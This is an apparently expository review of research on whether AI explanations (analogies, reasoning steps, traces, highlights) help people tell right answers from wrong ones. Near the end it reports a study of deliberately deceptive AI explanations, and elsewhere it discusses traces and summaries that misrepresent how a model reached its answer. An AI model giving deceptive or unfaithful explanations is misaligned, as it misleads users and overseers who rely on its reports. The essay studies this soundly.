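|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 82% | 85% |
| Label | 78% | 71% |
| Plain statement | 84% | 82% |
| Statement plus analogy | 77% | 76% |
| Analogy on demand | 79% | 76% |

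Participants in four of the five groups accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones. This holds even though rounding in the published averages could move each group's gap between the two rates by almost two points. Compared with the plain statement, the analogy lowered acceptance of right answers by about six points and of wrong answers by about five. It made people more reluctant to follow the AI, but not noticeably better or worse at telling when to follow it. The short label did best, with a gap of about seven points, but the differences in RSR between the groups were not significant, so this may be chance.

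The analogies did not improve understanding either. After the task, participants had to select the features that go with malignant and benign lesions. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had seen plain statements scored 0.58 and people who had also seen analogies scored 0.56. The test covered what each feature indicates but not how strongly, which put analogies at a slight disadvantage. He and colleagues had also expected analogies to reduce mental effort, but every group given explanations reported more effort than the group given only advice.

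### Why the analogies failed

Only 39.1% of the participants who had access to analogies found them helpful. The others gave several reasons. About 23% could not connect the comparison with the medical statement, 19% thought it made no sense, and 10% considered it unnecessary. One participant complained that it was "essentially saying water is wet". A comparison with a beak teaches nothing to people who already understand the phrase "definitely a sign of".

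He and colleagues suspect that plausibility played a part. People tend to assume that a plausible explanation comes with a correct answer, so an analogy that seems silly or irrelevant can make sound advice look unreliable. This would explain why acceptance of right and wrong answers fell by similar amounts. But the evidence is indirect. Participants who found the analogies helpful tended to trust the AI more, with correlations of around 0.3, but perceived helpfulness was not significantly related to their behaviour.

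Intuition may also have mattered. In written comments, 68 participants said they relied on it, including one who labelled a lesion malignant whenever the picture made them uncomfortable. An explanation of streaks and dots is unlikely to have much influence on a decision made this way.

The researchers see some promise in analogies on demand. Of the people who could choose whether to open an analogy, 52% found the analogies helpful, compared with 25% of those who saw them every time. RAIR and RSR were both four points higher in the on-demand group, but neither difference was significant. The higher ratings are easy to explain, because people who don't want an analogy are less likely to be annoyed by one they don't have to open.

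*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that brings these studies together, raises the opposite worry, that analogies may lead to overreliance by creating an illusion of explanatory depth (the feeling of understanding something better than one does). The skin-lesion results give this little support. Participants accepted 76% of wrong answers when given analogies, 82% when given plain statements and 85% when given advice alone.

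### A sound rule can still give a wrong answer

A more basic reason to doubt that such analogies could have helped is that they don't show whether the AI applied a rule correctly to the lesion in the photograph. "A beak is a definite sign of a bird" conveys only how strong the rule is.

Suppose the AI overlooks clearly visible streaks and concludes that the lesion is benign. Its explanation states that streaks are a sign of malignancy and that their absence supports "benign", then gives the beak comparison. The rule may be correct and the comparison may fit it perfectly, but the answer is wrong. A participant could notice this only by looking for streaks in the photograph, and knowing about beaks doesn't help with that.

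The way the experiment assigned analogies makes the point even clearer. The researchers kept 37 analogies and sorted them by template. The strength and direction of the evidence determined the template, and the software then picked one of its analogies at random. For a given template t, therefore,

P(analogy | t, AI right) = P(analogy | t, AI wrong)

The explanation contained no evidence beyond the plain statement. The analogy was meant to make that statement easier to understand, and it could still have helped in that way, but most people probably know what "definitely a sign of" means.

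The comparison may even have made the evidence seem stronger than it was. A feature became a "definite" sign because sᵢ passed a threshold in the model's arithmetic. The same model misclassified 35% of the melanomas in its validation data. (Beaks are not a definite sign of a bird either, since turtles have them.)

An analogy could avoid this objection if its content depended on the case. If hair covered part of the lesion and the system detected that it could not search that area for streaks, it could report this and add that the problem is like trying to rule out a bird when a branch hides the animal's head. The reader would understand that the missing streaks are weak evidence and could look at the photograph to see how much is hidden. The useful information would come from the system's check of the image, and the analogy would show someone with no medical training why it matters.

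An analogy with several connected relations could also help, because the reader could draw a conclusion from it and compare that conclusion with the answer. If the chatbot that wrongly promises a prepaid customer free roaming also compared the prepaid plan to a bus ticket for one city, the customer could work out that another city needs a second ticket, and would have a reason to doubt the promise. However, a model that is wrong about the rule is more likely to choose a ticket that is valid everywhere, so the comparison would have to come from a help article or another source that does not depend on the model's answer.

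The skin-lesion experiment used neither kind of analogy. He and colleagues acknowledge that they used analogies only to express how relevant a feature was, and that analogies can describe more complex structures.

### Comparing an AI's accuracy with a weather forecast

Analogies can also describe the AI system as a whole. In an experiment in He's dissertation, 281 people decided whether to approve loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure with a comparison to something about equally reliable: the five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

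The comparisons did not improve reliance. Participants who saw them made the right final decision 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the percentage and 54% for those who saw neither. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer, so the reason for the lower accuracy is unclear.

People who knew the subject very well rated the comparison 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who did not know the subject at all rated it 2.1. But familiarity with the subject had no significant effect on reliance. In a follow-up experiment, 248 people each saw comparisons from different subjects, and these did not lead to appropriate reliance either.

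An overall accuracy figure is the same for every loan application, so even people who understand it perfectly cannot use it to tell which answers are wrong. It can only help them decide how often to follow the AI. That would have been useful here, because people working alone in a pilot study were right only 43% of the time. He suggests that participants held back from following the AI because they overestimated their own ability. If so, they needed a better idea of their own accuracy, which a comparison that clarified the AI's accuracy could not provide.

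### Analogies written by language models

People wrote the analogies in all of these experiments. Language models can now produce analogies too, and education researchers have begun to test them. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), Shao, Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain ideas from physics and biology to students at a Chinese high school.

The model's analogies were often wrong. The researchers judged 16 of the first 30 to be free of errors, and stricter instructions did not improve this rate. When the model chose the best of three candidates for each of ten concepts, six of the ten were correct. All five biology analogies were good, including one that compared the immune response with a city's security system, but three of the five physics analogies contained errors.

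The test covered four concepts that the students had not yet learned. One group of 22 received textbook explanations, and another group of 22 received the same explanations with an analogy before each one. Shao and colleagues deliberately included a faulty analogy for nuclear fission and fusion, and a correct one for wave-particle duality that required some imagination. Each student answered 20 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in every answer.

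Students with analogies did significantly better in biology but not in physics. In interviews, they said the biology texts were long and the analogies gave them an overview, while the physics texts were short enough to understand directly. They were significantly more confident in both subjects. The effect on confidence was clearest for wave-particle duality, where the analogy had no significant effect on accuracy. In both groups, confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.2 at most).

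Even a good analogy could mislead. On one question about the immune response, students given both the analogy and the textbook passage scored 27 percentage points lower than those given only the passage. The passage explained which cells recognise foreign substances and which release antibodies. The analogy covered only the release of antibodies, and some students wrongly concluded that the same cells do both. Two of the four students interviewed from the analogy group said they read the analogy first and, if the answer seemed clear, did not go back to the textbook passage, even though it was on the same sheet.

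Some students noticed that the fission analogy was faulty, but the group with analogies did no better than the other group on any of the five questions about that concept. Shao and colleagues conclude that such analogies are not yet suitable for students learning on their own. They also report positive classroom feedback and better homework from a second study, in which two teachers chose and edited the model's analogies over 12 lessons. These results depend on the teachers' corrections as well as the analogies.

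An online study of adults also found more confidence without clearly better quiz results. In *LLM-Generated Personalized Analogies to Foster AI Literacy in Adult Novices*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) taught 60 people about two AI techniques. Half of them received analogies that GPT-4 wrote based on their interests and previous knowledge. This group's quiz scores rose by 2.56 points, compared with 2.64 for people with standard material, but they reported grasping the ideas faster and feeling more confident about explaining them to others.

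Experts who marked the participants' written answers found that understanding and application improved more with personalised analogies than with the standard material, but accuracy improved slightly less. These figures may be unreliable because Cao and colleagues print the same numbers as average gains and, with a minus sign, as test statistics, which suggests a reporting error. The standard material also contained some generic analogies, so the study is closer to a comparison of personalised and ordinary analogies than to a test of analogies against none.

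None of these experiments shows what happens when a chatbot adds an everyday analogy to an answer that may be false. The classifier experiments measured reliance on right and wrong advice, but with short comparisons drawn from a fixed list. The students and adult learners read analogies written by a language model, but the rest of their material was correct, and they had no AI answer to accept or reject. *Fact or Fiction* did test "analogical" explanations on a language model's answers, but these may have been similar cases rather than everyday analogies.

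## The view that visible steps let users find the mistake

A chain of steps might help readers find a mistake better than an analogy would, because they can check each part of the AI's argument separately. For example, readers cannot tell from a comparison with beaks and birds whether the AI overlooked the streaks in a photograph.

The case for visible steps rests on the logical rule that an argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise or one step that doesn't follow from what came before. If the answer shows every premise and step, a reader who checks each line properly will find the mistake. Each line is also much shorter than the whole problem, so checking it should take less skill than solving the problem.

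### An error in arithmetic

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems that researchers use to test language models, includes a question about a bathroom floor. The floor has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and the question asks for its area in square feet. This made-up solution contains one error:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
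3. 60 inches is 5 feet.
4. 120 inches is 12 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

"60 square feet" is a believable size for a bathroom, so a reader who saw only the answer would have to solve the problem to reject it. With the steps, the reader only has to notice that 12 feet is 144 inches, not 120. The length is really 10 feet and the area 50 square feet. But a reader who checks only the last line, step 5, will miss the mistake, because that step does correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

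The argument works here because the reader can check each line. The numbers are in the question, and most adults can multiply them and convert inches to feet.

### When the steps are themselves unsupported claims

Now suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize, a major architecture award, before Frank Gehry did. The chatbot answers "yes" and gives these steps:

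1. Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House.
2. Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 1985.
3. Gehry won it in 1989.
4. 1985 is earlier than 1989, so the answer is yes.

Only step 4 contains an inference, and it is sound. The other three steps are unsupported factual claims. Step 2 is false, since Utzon won in 2003, but a reader would have to know this already or look it up, as with the false step about the platypus.

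The steps show the reader what to look up, but checking them takes effort. In a small test in *Verify-and-Edit* (2023), two volunteers picked the more factually consistent chain from each pair of reasoning chains for 50 factual questions. They used Google for every question and spent about a minute and a half on each. Even then, their choices agreed only modestly (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

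### Changing how the steps look

Most experiments on this format use mathematics or logic, where the argument for it is strongest. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better display makes errors easier to find. They gave 125 university students ten worked solutions to GSM8K problems. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion, a miscount or a missing step. Students judged whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step in any they thought was wrong.

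One group read the steps as plain text. The other three groups saw them next to a summary of the problem, with each quantity in its own colour and buttons for moving through the solution. One of these groups saw text that appeared one step at a time, another saw simplified computer code, and the third saw a graph with lines connecting each quantity to the ones calculated from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, generated the displays.

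| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays beat plain text significantly on both measures of accuracy. No two displays differed significantly in time. (Zhou and colleagues print an identical test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which suggests a reporting error.)

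The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. A display that only made students more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement.

A short calculation helps to rule this out for the graph. If r is the share of wrong solutions that a group rejected and a is the share of correct solutions that it accepted, then

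overall accuracy = 0.9r + 0.1a

With plain text, r can be at most 73.5 ÷ 90, or 82%, even if the students accepted none of the correct solutions. With the graph, r must be at least (85.6 − 10) ÷ 90, or 84%, even if they accepted all of them. Students with the graph therefore rejected more wrong solutions. For the other two displays, the possible ranges overlap with that of plain text, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether students rejected more wrong solutions. The figures for locating the faulty step are stronger evidence for all three displays, because students can't find the wrong step just by being more suspicious in general.

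It remains unclear whether the new displays also made students reject correct solutions more often, because each student saw only one correct solution. Every group saw steps, so the experiment shows that layout matters but not that steps are better than a bare answer. The university students were also checking school arithmetic, where they could judge every line from their own knowledge.

### Highlighting the facts that a step uses

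Some mistakes come from misreading the question, such as using 12 tiles in the tile problem where the question has 20. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tried to make such mistakes visible by prompting a model to mark the key facts in a question and mark them again wherever they reappear in its steps. The interface shows matching facts in the same colour.

In the test of the colours, 63 students each checked ten solutions to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions, with a limit of two minutes per solution. The solutions came from 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the coloured version and the others saw the same text without colours.

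| | Plain steps | Highlighted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28% | 45% |
| Agreement gap | 51 points | 39 points |
| Seconds per solution | 62 | 47 |

Highlighting made students about a quarter faster, but it also made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Scores varied widely within both groups. If the published spreads are standard deviations and the groups were about equal in size, the increase in right answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the increase in wrong answers accepted probably isn't.

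Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are right more often than wrong, and they estimate that highlighting would still improve accuracy on real datasets. Their own figures show when this would happen. Highlighting gained 5.7 points on right answers and lost 17.4 points on wrong ones, so for a model that is right a share p of the time, the two effects cancel when

5.7p = 17.4(1 − p)

which gives p of about 0.75. Above that, highlighting raises overall accuracy even though students miss more of the errors.

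The tile problem suggests why colours might mislead students. The colours would correctly link "10", "20" and "six-inch" in the solution to the same facts in the question. The error is in the conversion from inches to feet, which involves no fact from the question. A student who sees that all the colours match may assume the solution is correct and stop reading. The time saved is consistent with this, although the experiment did not record what the students read.

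The displays in Zhou's experiment also used colours, and students who saw these displays did better, possibly because they had to name the faulty step whenever they rejected a solution. Matching colours would not have helped them do that, so they had more reason to follow the calculation.

### Flagging steps that are probably wrong

Software can also check the steps before the user sees them. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a system called ReasonDiag to do this, described in *When the Chain Breaks*. First, a language model splits the reasoning into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and records which earlier sentences each one depends on. Next, a fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about the factual claims. Finally, another model translates the inferences into formal logic, and a solver program tests whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

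The ReasonDiag example asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The chain puts the launch in 1992 and subtracts correctly to get 33. A reader who doesn't know that Hubble was launched in 1990 would see nothing wrong. The logic check would find no error in the subtraction, but the web search can find evidence against the date. ReasonDiag therefore adds information from outside the model, which the Pritzker chain lacked, and makes the stepwise explanation partly source-based.

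The system flags a claim whenever the web sources conflict or the search finds none, because its designers preferred false alarms to missed errors. Users can open the evidence and judge the claim themselves. A step without a flag may be more dangerous, since readers could easily assume it was verified when the checker missed an error.

The researchers evaluated ReasonDiag with a technical test of its error detector, two case studies and interviews with 16 people. They conclude that it helped users understand chains and find faulty steps. Interviews cannot show how often users would accept wrong answers that the system fails to flag, or reject right answers because of a false alarm. Measuring this would take an experiment like Zhou's, but with a more even mix of right and wrong chains.

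### Response length, and steps that contradict the answer

A chain of reasoning should be most useful when its steps plainly lead to a different conclusion from the one the model gives, because the reader can then find the mistake without outside knowledge. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested errors of this kind, although it mainly studied response length.

They gave 24 working professionals 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each item came with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, OpenAI's default ChatGPT model in August 2025. Participants judged whether each response was correct. Eight were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the steps intact.

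One item gives the statement that freedom of speech is important in modern society and essential to democracy. The question is whether this assumes that free speech has not always been important in democracies. According to the model's steps, the statement is about the present and implies nothing about history, so the answer is "no". With the kind of error the researchers planted, the same steps would end in "yes".

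Participants often missed such errors. In the study's statistical model, the chance of rejecting a wrong response was 25% for short responses, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. The chance of accepting a right response was 72%, 81% and 80%, respectively. The agreement gap was therefore slightly below zero for short responses, about 35 points for medium ones and about 10 points for long ones.

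Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length, but the evidence for it is weak. Responses ranged only from 42 to 150 words, so even the long ones were short by the standards of current chatbots. Length also varied between items, because the researchers sorted the responses into three groups after generating them instead of writing short, medium and long versions for each item. With only seven wrong responses across the three groups, one or two easy items could have produced the peak at medium length. The team also did not measure reading time.

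The low rate of rejection at every length matters more for the stepwise format. Participants tended to accept a conclusion that contradicted the correct reasoning on the screen. A few noticed, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the steps from the conclusion on the screen. An interface could also hide the conclusion until the reader has drawn one from the steps, which would make a mismatch hard to overlook.

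### The long traces of reasoning models

The chains in these experiments had a few steps. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, can produce dozens of steps or more than a hundred. This text, called a reasoning trace, often includes false starts, repeated checks and changes of plan.

Length weakens the argument for steps, even for a careful reader. Suppose a reader wrongly objects to a small share f of sound steps. If such slips are independent, the chance of at least one false objection in a faultless chain of n steps is

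1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 2%, this is about 10% for five steps and 87% for a hundred. Checking a hundred steps at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 minutes. In ReasonDiag's survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, several complained that traces were too long and that they could not connect conclusions to premises when the model kept revising its reasoning.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how such traces affect people's judgement. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Groups of 25 saw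 R1's answer alone, with its full trace, or with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The summary is closest to everyday use, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users summaries instead of raw traces.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
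| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion, as stated, that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The increase for right answers was 15 points larger than the change for wrong ones, which could be chance, since each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. The figures also don't support the hope that readers would use the steps to catch mistakes, because people accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without a trace.

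Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and these ratings were a poor guide to correctness. They called the trace helpful in 57% of cases. The published percentages imply that they rejected only about 16% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 78% when they did not. Yet wrong answers were nearly as common with traces they found helpful (45%) as with those they did not (56%). People may have trusted an answer because its trace seemed clear, or called the trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

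Other studies of traces collected only ratings. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) asked 15 computer-science and healthcare researchers to rate traces for medical calculations on clarity and ease of following. They did not ask participants whether the answers were correct, because many lacked the medical knowledge to judge. Pal, Bau and Singh also removed any explicit statement of the answer from each trace, gave the trace to other models, and recorded how often those models agreed with each other. Agreement rose from 25% without a trace to as much as 66% with one, though some of this was agreement on the same wrong answer. People's ratings followed this agreement more closely than they followed accuracy. This evidence is weak because the study compared only four kinds of trace, but it suggests that people may prefer traces that lead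 smoothly to a conclusion, even a false one.

Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, let 16 people edit a model's reasoning as a branching tree. Participants reported more control and a better grasp of the model's assumptions than with a simpler editor. The tasks were personal decisions without a single right answer. Removing an assumption that doesn't fit helps with a question such as where to go on holiday, but this differs from catching a false statement.

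### Does it matter if the steps are not how the model reached its answer?

Critics of displayed reasoning object that the steps may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models produced correct answers after writing traces that made no sense as reasoning, and in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to that of the answer. The critics argue that reading the steps therefore does little to help people judge whether to believe the answer.

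Users cannot detect this problem from how helpful an explanation seems. Another group in the same study saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. These explanations could not record R1's reasoning, yet participants rated them helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI reached its answer, a far higher rate than for the actual traces.

The best reply is that readers can check a chain of reasoning as an argument, however the model produced it, as they could with ChatGPT's text about echidnas. If the premises are true and every step follows, the answer is correct even if the model guessed it and made up the steps afterwards. Mathematicians judge published proofs the same way, and few proofs record how their authors first found the result.

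This reply applies only to readers who check every step. A reader who checks three of ten steps, finds them sound and trusts the rest is relying on the model for the other seven. Readers who trust the answer because the model seems to have worked carefully are relying on it for everything, so it matters a great deal whether the text reflects any real work.

A bad step shows that the argument fails, but the answer may still be right. The model may have reached the answer another way, or made the mistake in a line of reasoning that it later abandoned. Readers who reject an answer at the first bad step will reject some correct answers, particularly when the reasoning is long.

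The reply does not account for summaries of the reasoning. The model that writes the summary may leave out the faulty step or correct it without noting the change. The reader can then check every line shown, find nothing wrong and accept a false answer, because the summary no longer contains the mistake.

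## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the answer is right

A reader who finds no mistake in a tidy summary of the model's reasoning may trust a false answer more than someone who saw only the answer. Sceptics think every format carries this risk, because fluent reasons make people more willing to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. They therefore think the choice between sources, cases, analogies and steps matters little, unless the explanation lets the user verify something.

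### How the view arose

By 2020, a series of experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments would have done better alone. In one experiment, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations would have produced the same kind of improvement just by making people follow the AI's advice.

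The team therefore ran an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally good at the tasks. Crowd workers either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

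On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% when the AI also highlighted words supporting its recommendation. Both groups beat the AI and people working alone (82%), so the advice helped, but the explanations did not improve accuracy further. They made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This change in behaviour does not show up in the averages. Only eight of the 50 beer recommendations were wrong, so a one-point gain on the other 42 offsets a loss of about five points on those eight.

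On book reviews, by contrast, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these particular errors themselves. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be careful. Each set of reviews contained eight wrong recommendations and the LSAT set contained seven, so one or two unusual items could greatly affect any of these results.

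The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence against the recommendation whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

### The argument from verification

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on that experiment, later offered a theory of why explanations so often disappoint (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). They set themselves a demanding standard they call complementary performance, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

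1. To reach this standard, a person has to accept the AI's right answers and reject at least some of its wrong ones.
2. People who cannot check an answer have to follow a blanket policy, such as always trusting the AI or always ignoring it.
3. An explanation therefore helps with a single decision only if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch.
4. Most explanations in experiments show what influenced the model, which leaves open whether its answer is right.
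5. Many tasks offer no cheap way to check an answer, whatever the explanation.

Their model case is a maze. The AI claims that a route to the exit exists and draws it. Finding a route may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn line and see whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems are similar, in that finding a solution seems to take exponential time in the worst case but checking a proposed one is quick. The check can confirm that a route exists but cannot rule one out, because the maze may still have a route when the drawn line crosses a wall.

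If the question changes slightly, so that the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, the same drawing can be almost useless because it shows a path to only one of them. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would solve this. It would help, but the reader would still have to trust that each path is the shortest one to its exit.

They make the same point about text with two highlighted passages. One, from an encyclopaedia, states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which confirms his birthplace if the reader trusts the encyclopaedia. The other, from a film review, praises the special effects, which supports the AI's verdict that the review is positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Both highlights have the same format, but only the first lets the reader verify the answer.

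The argument overstates how helpless people are without verification. Bansal's participants needed only a confidence score and their own reading of the reviews to outperform both the AI and unaided people. The argument is more convincing when it is limited to what an explanation adds to the score and the person's own reading.

Fok and Weld support it with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and all five reached complementary performance. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not. In the remaining three, the AI's advice and confidence scores had the same effect without explanations.

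This fit is less impressive than it looks, because they classified the explanations after the results were public. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the studies without complementary performance because the AI was better than top trivia players.

The standard is also stricter than the agreement gap, because a format can help people tell right answers from wrong ones without making the team better than the AI. The food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is listed as a failure in the table because people with explanations did slightly worse than the AI, but photographs of similar meals gave people a wider agreement gap than ingredient lists did.

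### A task where nobody can check the answer

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will not commit another crime, and gives the defendant's age and clean record as reasons. A judge deciding on bail cannot check the prediction, because it is about the future. The theory implies that the explanation should not help the judge tell whether the prediction is correct, and the results of the three recidivism experiments in Fok and Weld's table are consistent with this.

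Imagine 100 defendants with identical files, of whom 30 will reoffend. The best prediction for each is "will not reoffend", which is right for 70 and wrong for 30. The AI gives the same answer and the same reasons for all 100. A judge who relies only on the file and the explanation therefore has no basis for accepting the right predictions at a higher rate than the wrong ones, so the expected agreement gap is zero, however good the explanation is.

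Fok and Weld use a similar example, two identical loan applications with different outcomes, to criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance. They prefer to ask whether people relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. This seems fairer for predictions about human behaviour, but the agreement gap is still a reasonable test for a question such as whether echidnas lay eggs, which has a fixed answer that anyone can look up.

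Explanations could still help the judge somewhat. If the AI cites a clean record but the court file lists two convictions, the judge has good reason to discount the prediction without knowing the future. A link to the file would make this mistake easy to find, while an everyday analogy would not. The theory allows for such cases. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer by pointing to a spot outside the lung. They expect flaws like this to be rare, since an AI can give credible reasons for a wrong answer, as with the film review. It can also reach a correct answer through a flawed chain of steps.

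"Verify" therefore has to cover exposing a false premise as well as confirming an answer. But if researchers count every explanation that helps as one that allowed verification, no experiment could contradict the theory. They could avoid this by first measuring how quickly and accurately people check answers with each explanation, then predicting which explanations will improve decisions.

### Feeling sure and being right

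If explanations persuade without informing, people should become more confident without becoming much more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) treats this as an open question, noting that explanations may mainly affect confidence and do little to improve decisions.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to guess how GPT-4 would answer a related question. If the first question was "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", for example, the related one might be about a sports car. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

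That is about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which may be due to chance, although Hong and Roth interpret it as a modest gain. Participants saw explanations only in the second phase, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again. They did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail led them away from a correct guess. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

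Participants predicted the model's answers and did not judge whether they were true. The food experiment showed that an explanation can work well for one of these tasks and badly for the other. The result is therefore good evidence that explanations can inflate confidence, but it doesn't show that people accepted more false answers.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, did measure acceptance. They gave 136 people short texts with questions and answers, four right and four wrong for each person, and asked whether each answer was correct. Some groups also saw highlights or written explanations. These came from people or from software, but participants believed an AI had produced them all.

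Participants found highlights made by people much more helpful than those made by software, but the human highlights did not lead to better judgements. Participants were right 72% of the time with human highlights and 79% with none. They scored 81% with highlights from a method called integrated gradients, which they rated as the least helpful. On a separate set of questions, they scored 68% with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with no explanation. None of these differences was significant.

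A simple reason, under the theory of verification, is that every group had the text containing the answer on the screen, so participants could check the answer without an explanation. Even so, across all groups they accepted 48% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones.

People who trusted the AI more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.38), as were those who rated it more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues point out that distrust was useful with an AI that was wrong half the time. But distrusting every answer equally would not have helped. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy rises only if there is a bigger gap between how often people agree with right answers and how often they agree with wrong ones. The less trusting participants may have read the text more carefully. Catching errors may also have lowered their trust, since they rated it at the end.

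Ratings can mislead designers as well as users. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models wrote explanations and other models scored them. Its explanations of how to find faults in electrical circuits scored higher than the alternatives, and experts then checked the best ones. But in an exploratory trial, people who studied these explanations did no better than people who taught themselves from examples.

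### Explanations that are wrong or meant to deceive

Deliberate deception is a harder test of whether readers can resist bad reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people each judged 20 trivia statements or news headlines. An AI labelled each item true or false, sometimes honestly and sometimes deceptively. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation.

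Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive labels did, as the sceptics would expect. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations, which goes further than the claim that explanations support right and wrong answers alike. This may be because a deceptive model can invent facts that suit its case, while an honest one has to work with the facts available. A model that is wrong by accident, however, may undermine its own answer, as ChatGPT did when it mentioned echidnas.

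An explanation can also be incorrect when the answer is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people sort buildings by architectural style. Some worked alone, and others received AI advice with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. Incorrect explanations attached to correct advice made people perform worse, both while they had the AI's help and afterwards, when they classified buildings on their own.

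In a hypothetical example, an AI correctly calls a church Gothic but gives its round arches as the reason. Accepting the answer is the right decision and would count as a success on every measure of reliance. But round arches are typical of Romanesque churches, so the same user may get the next church wrong.

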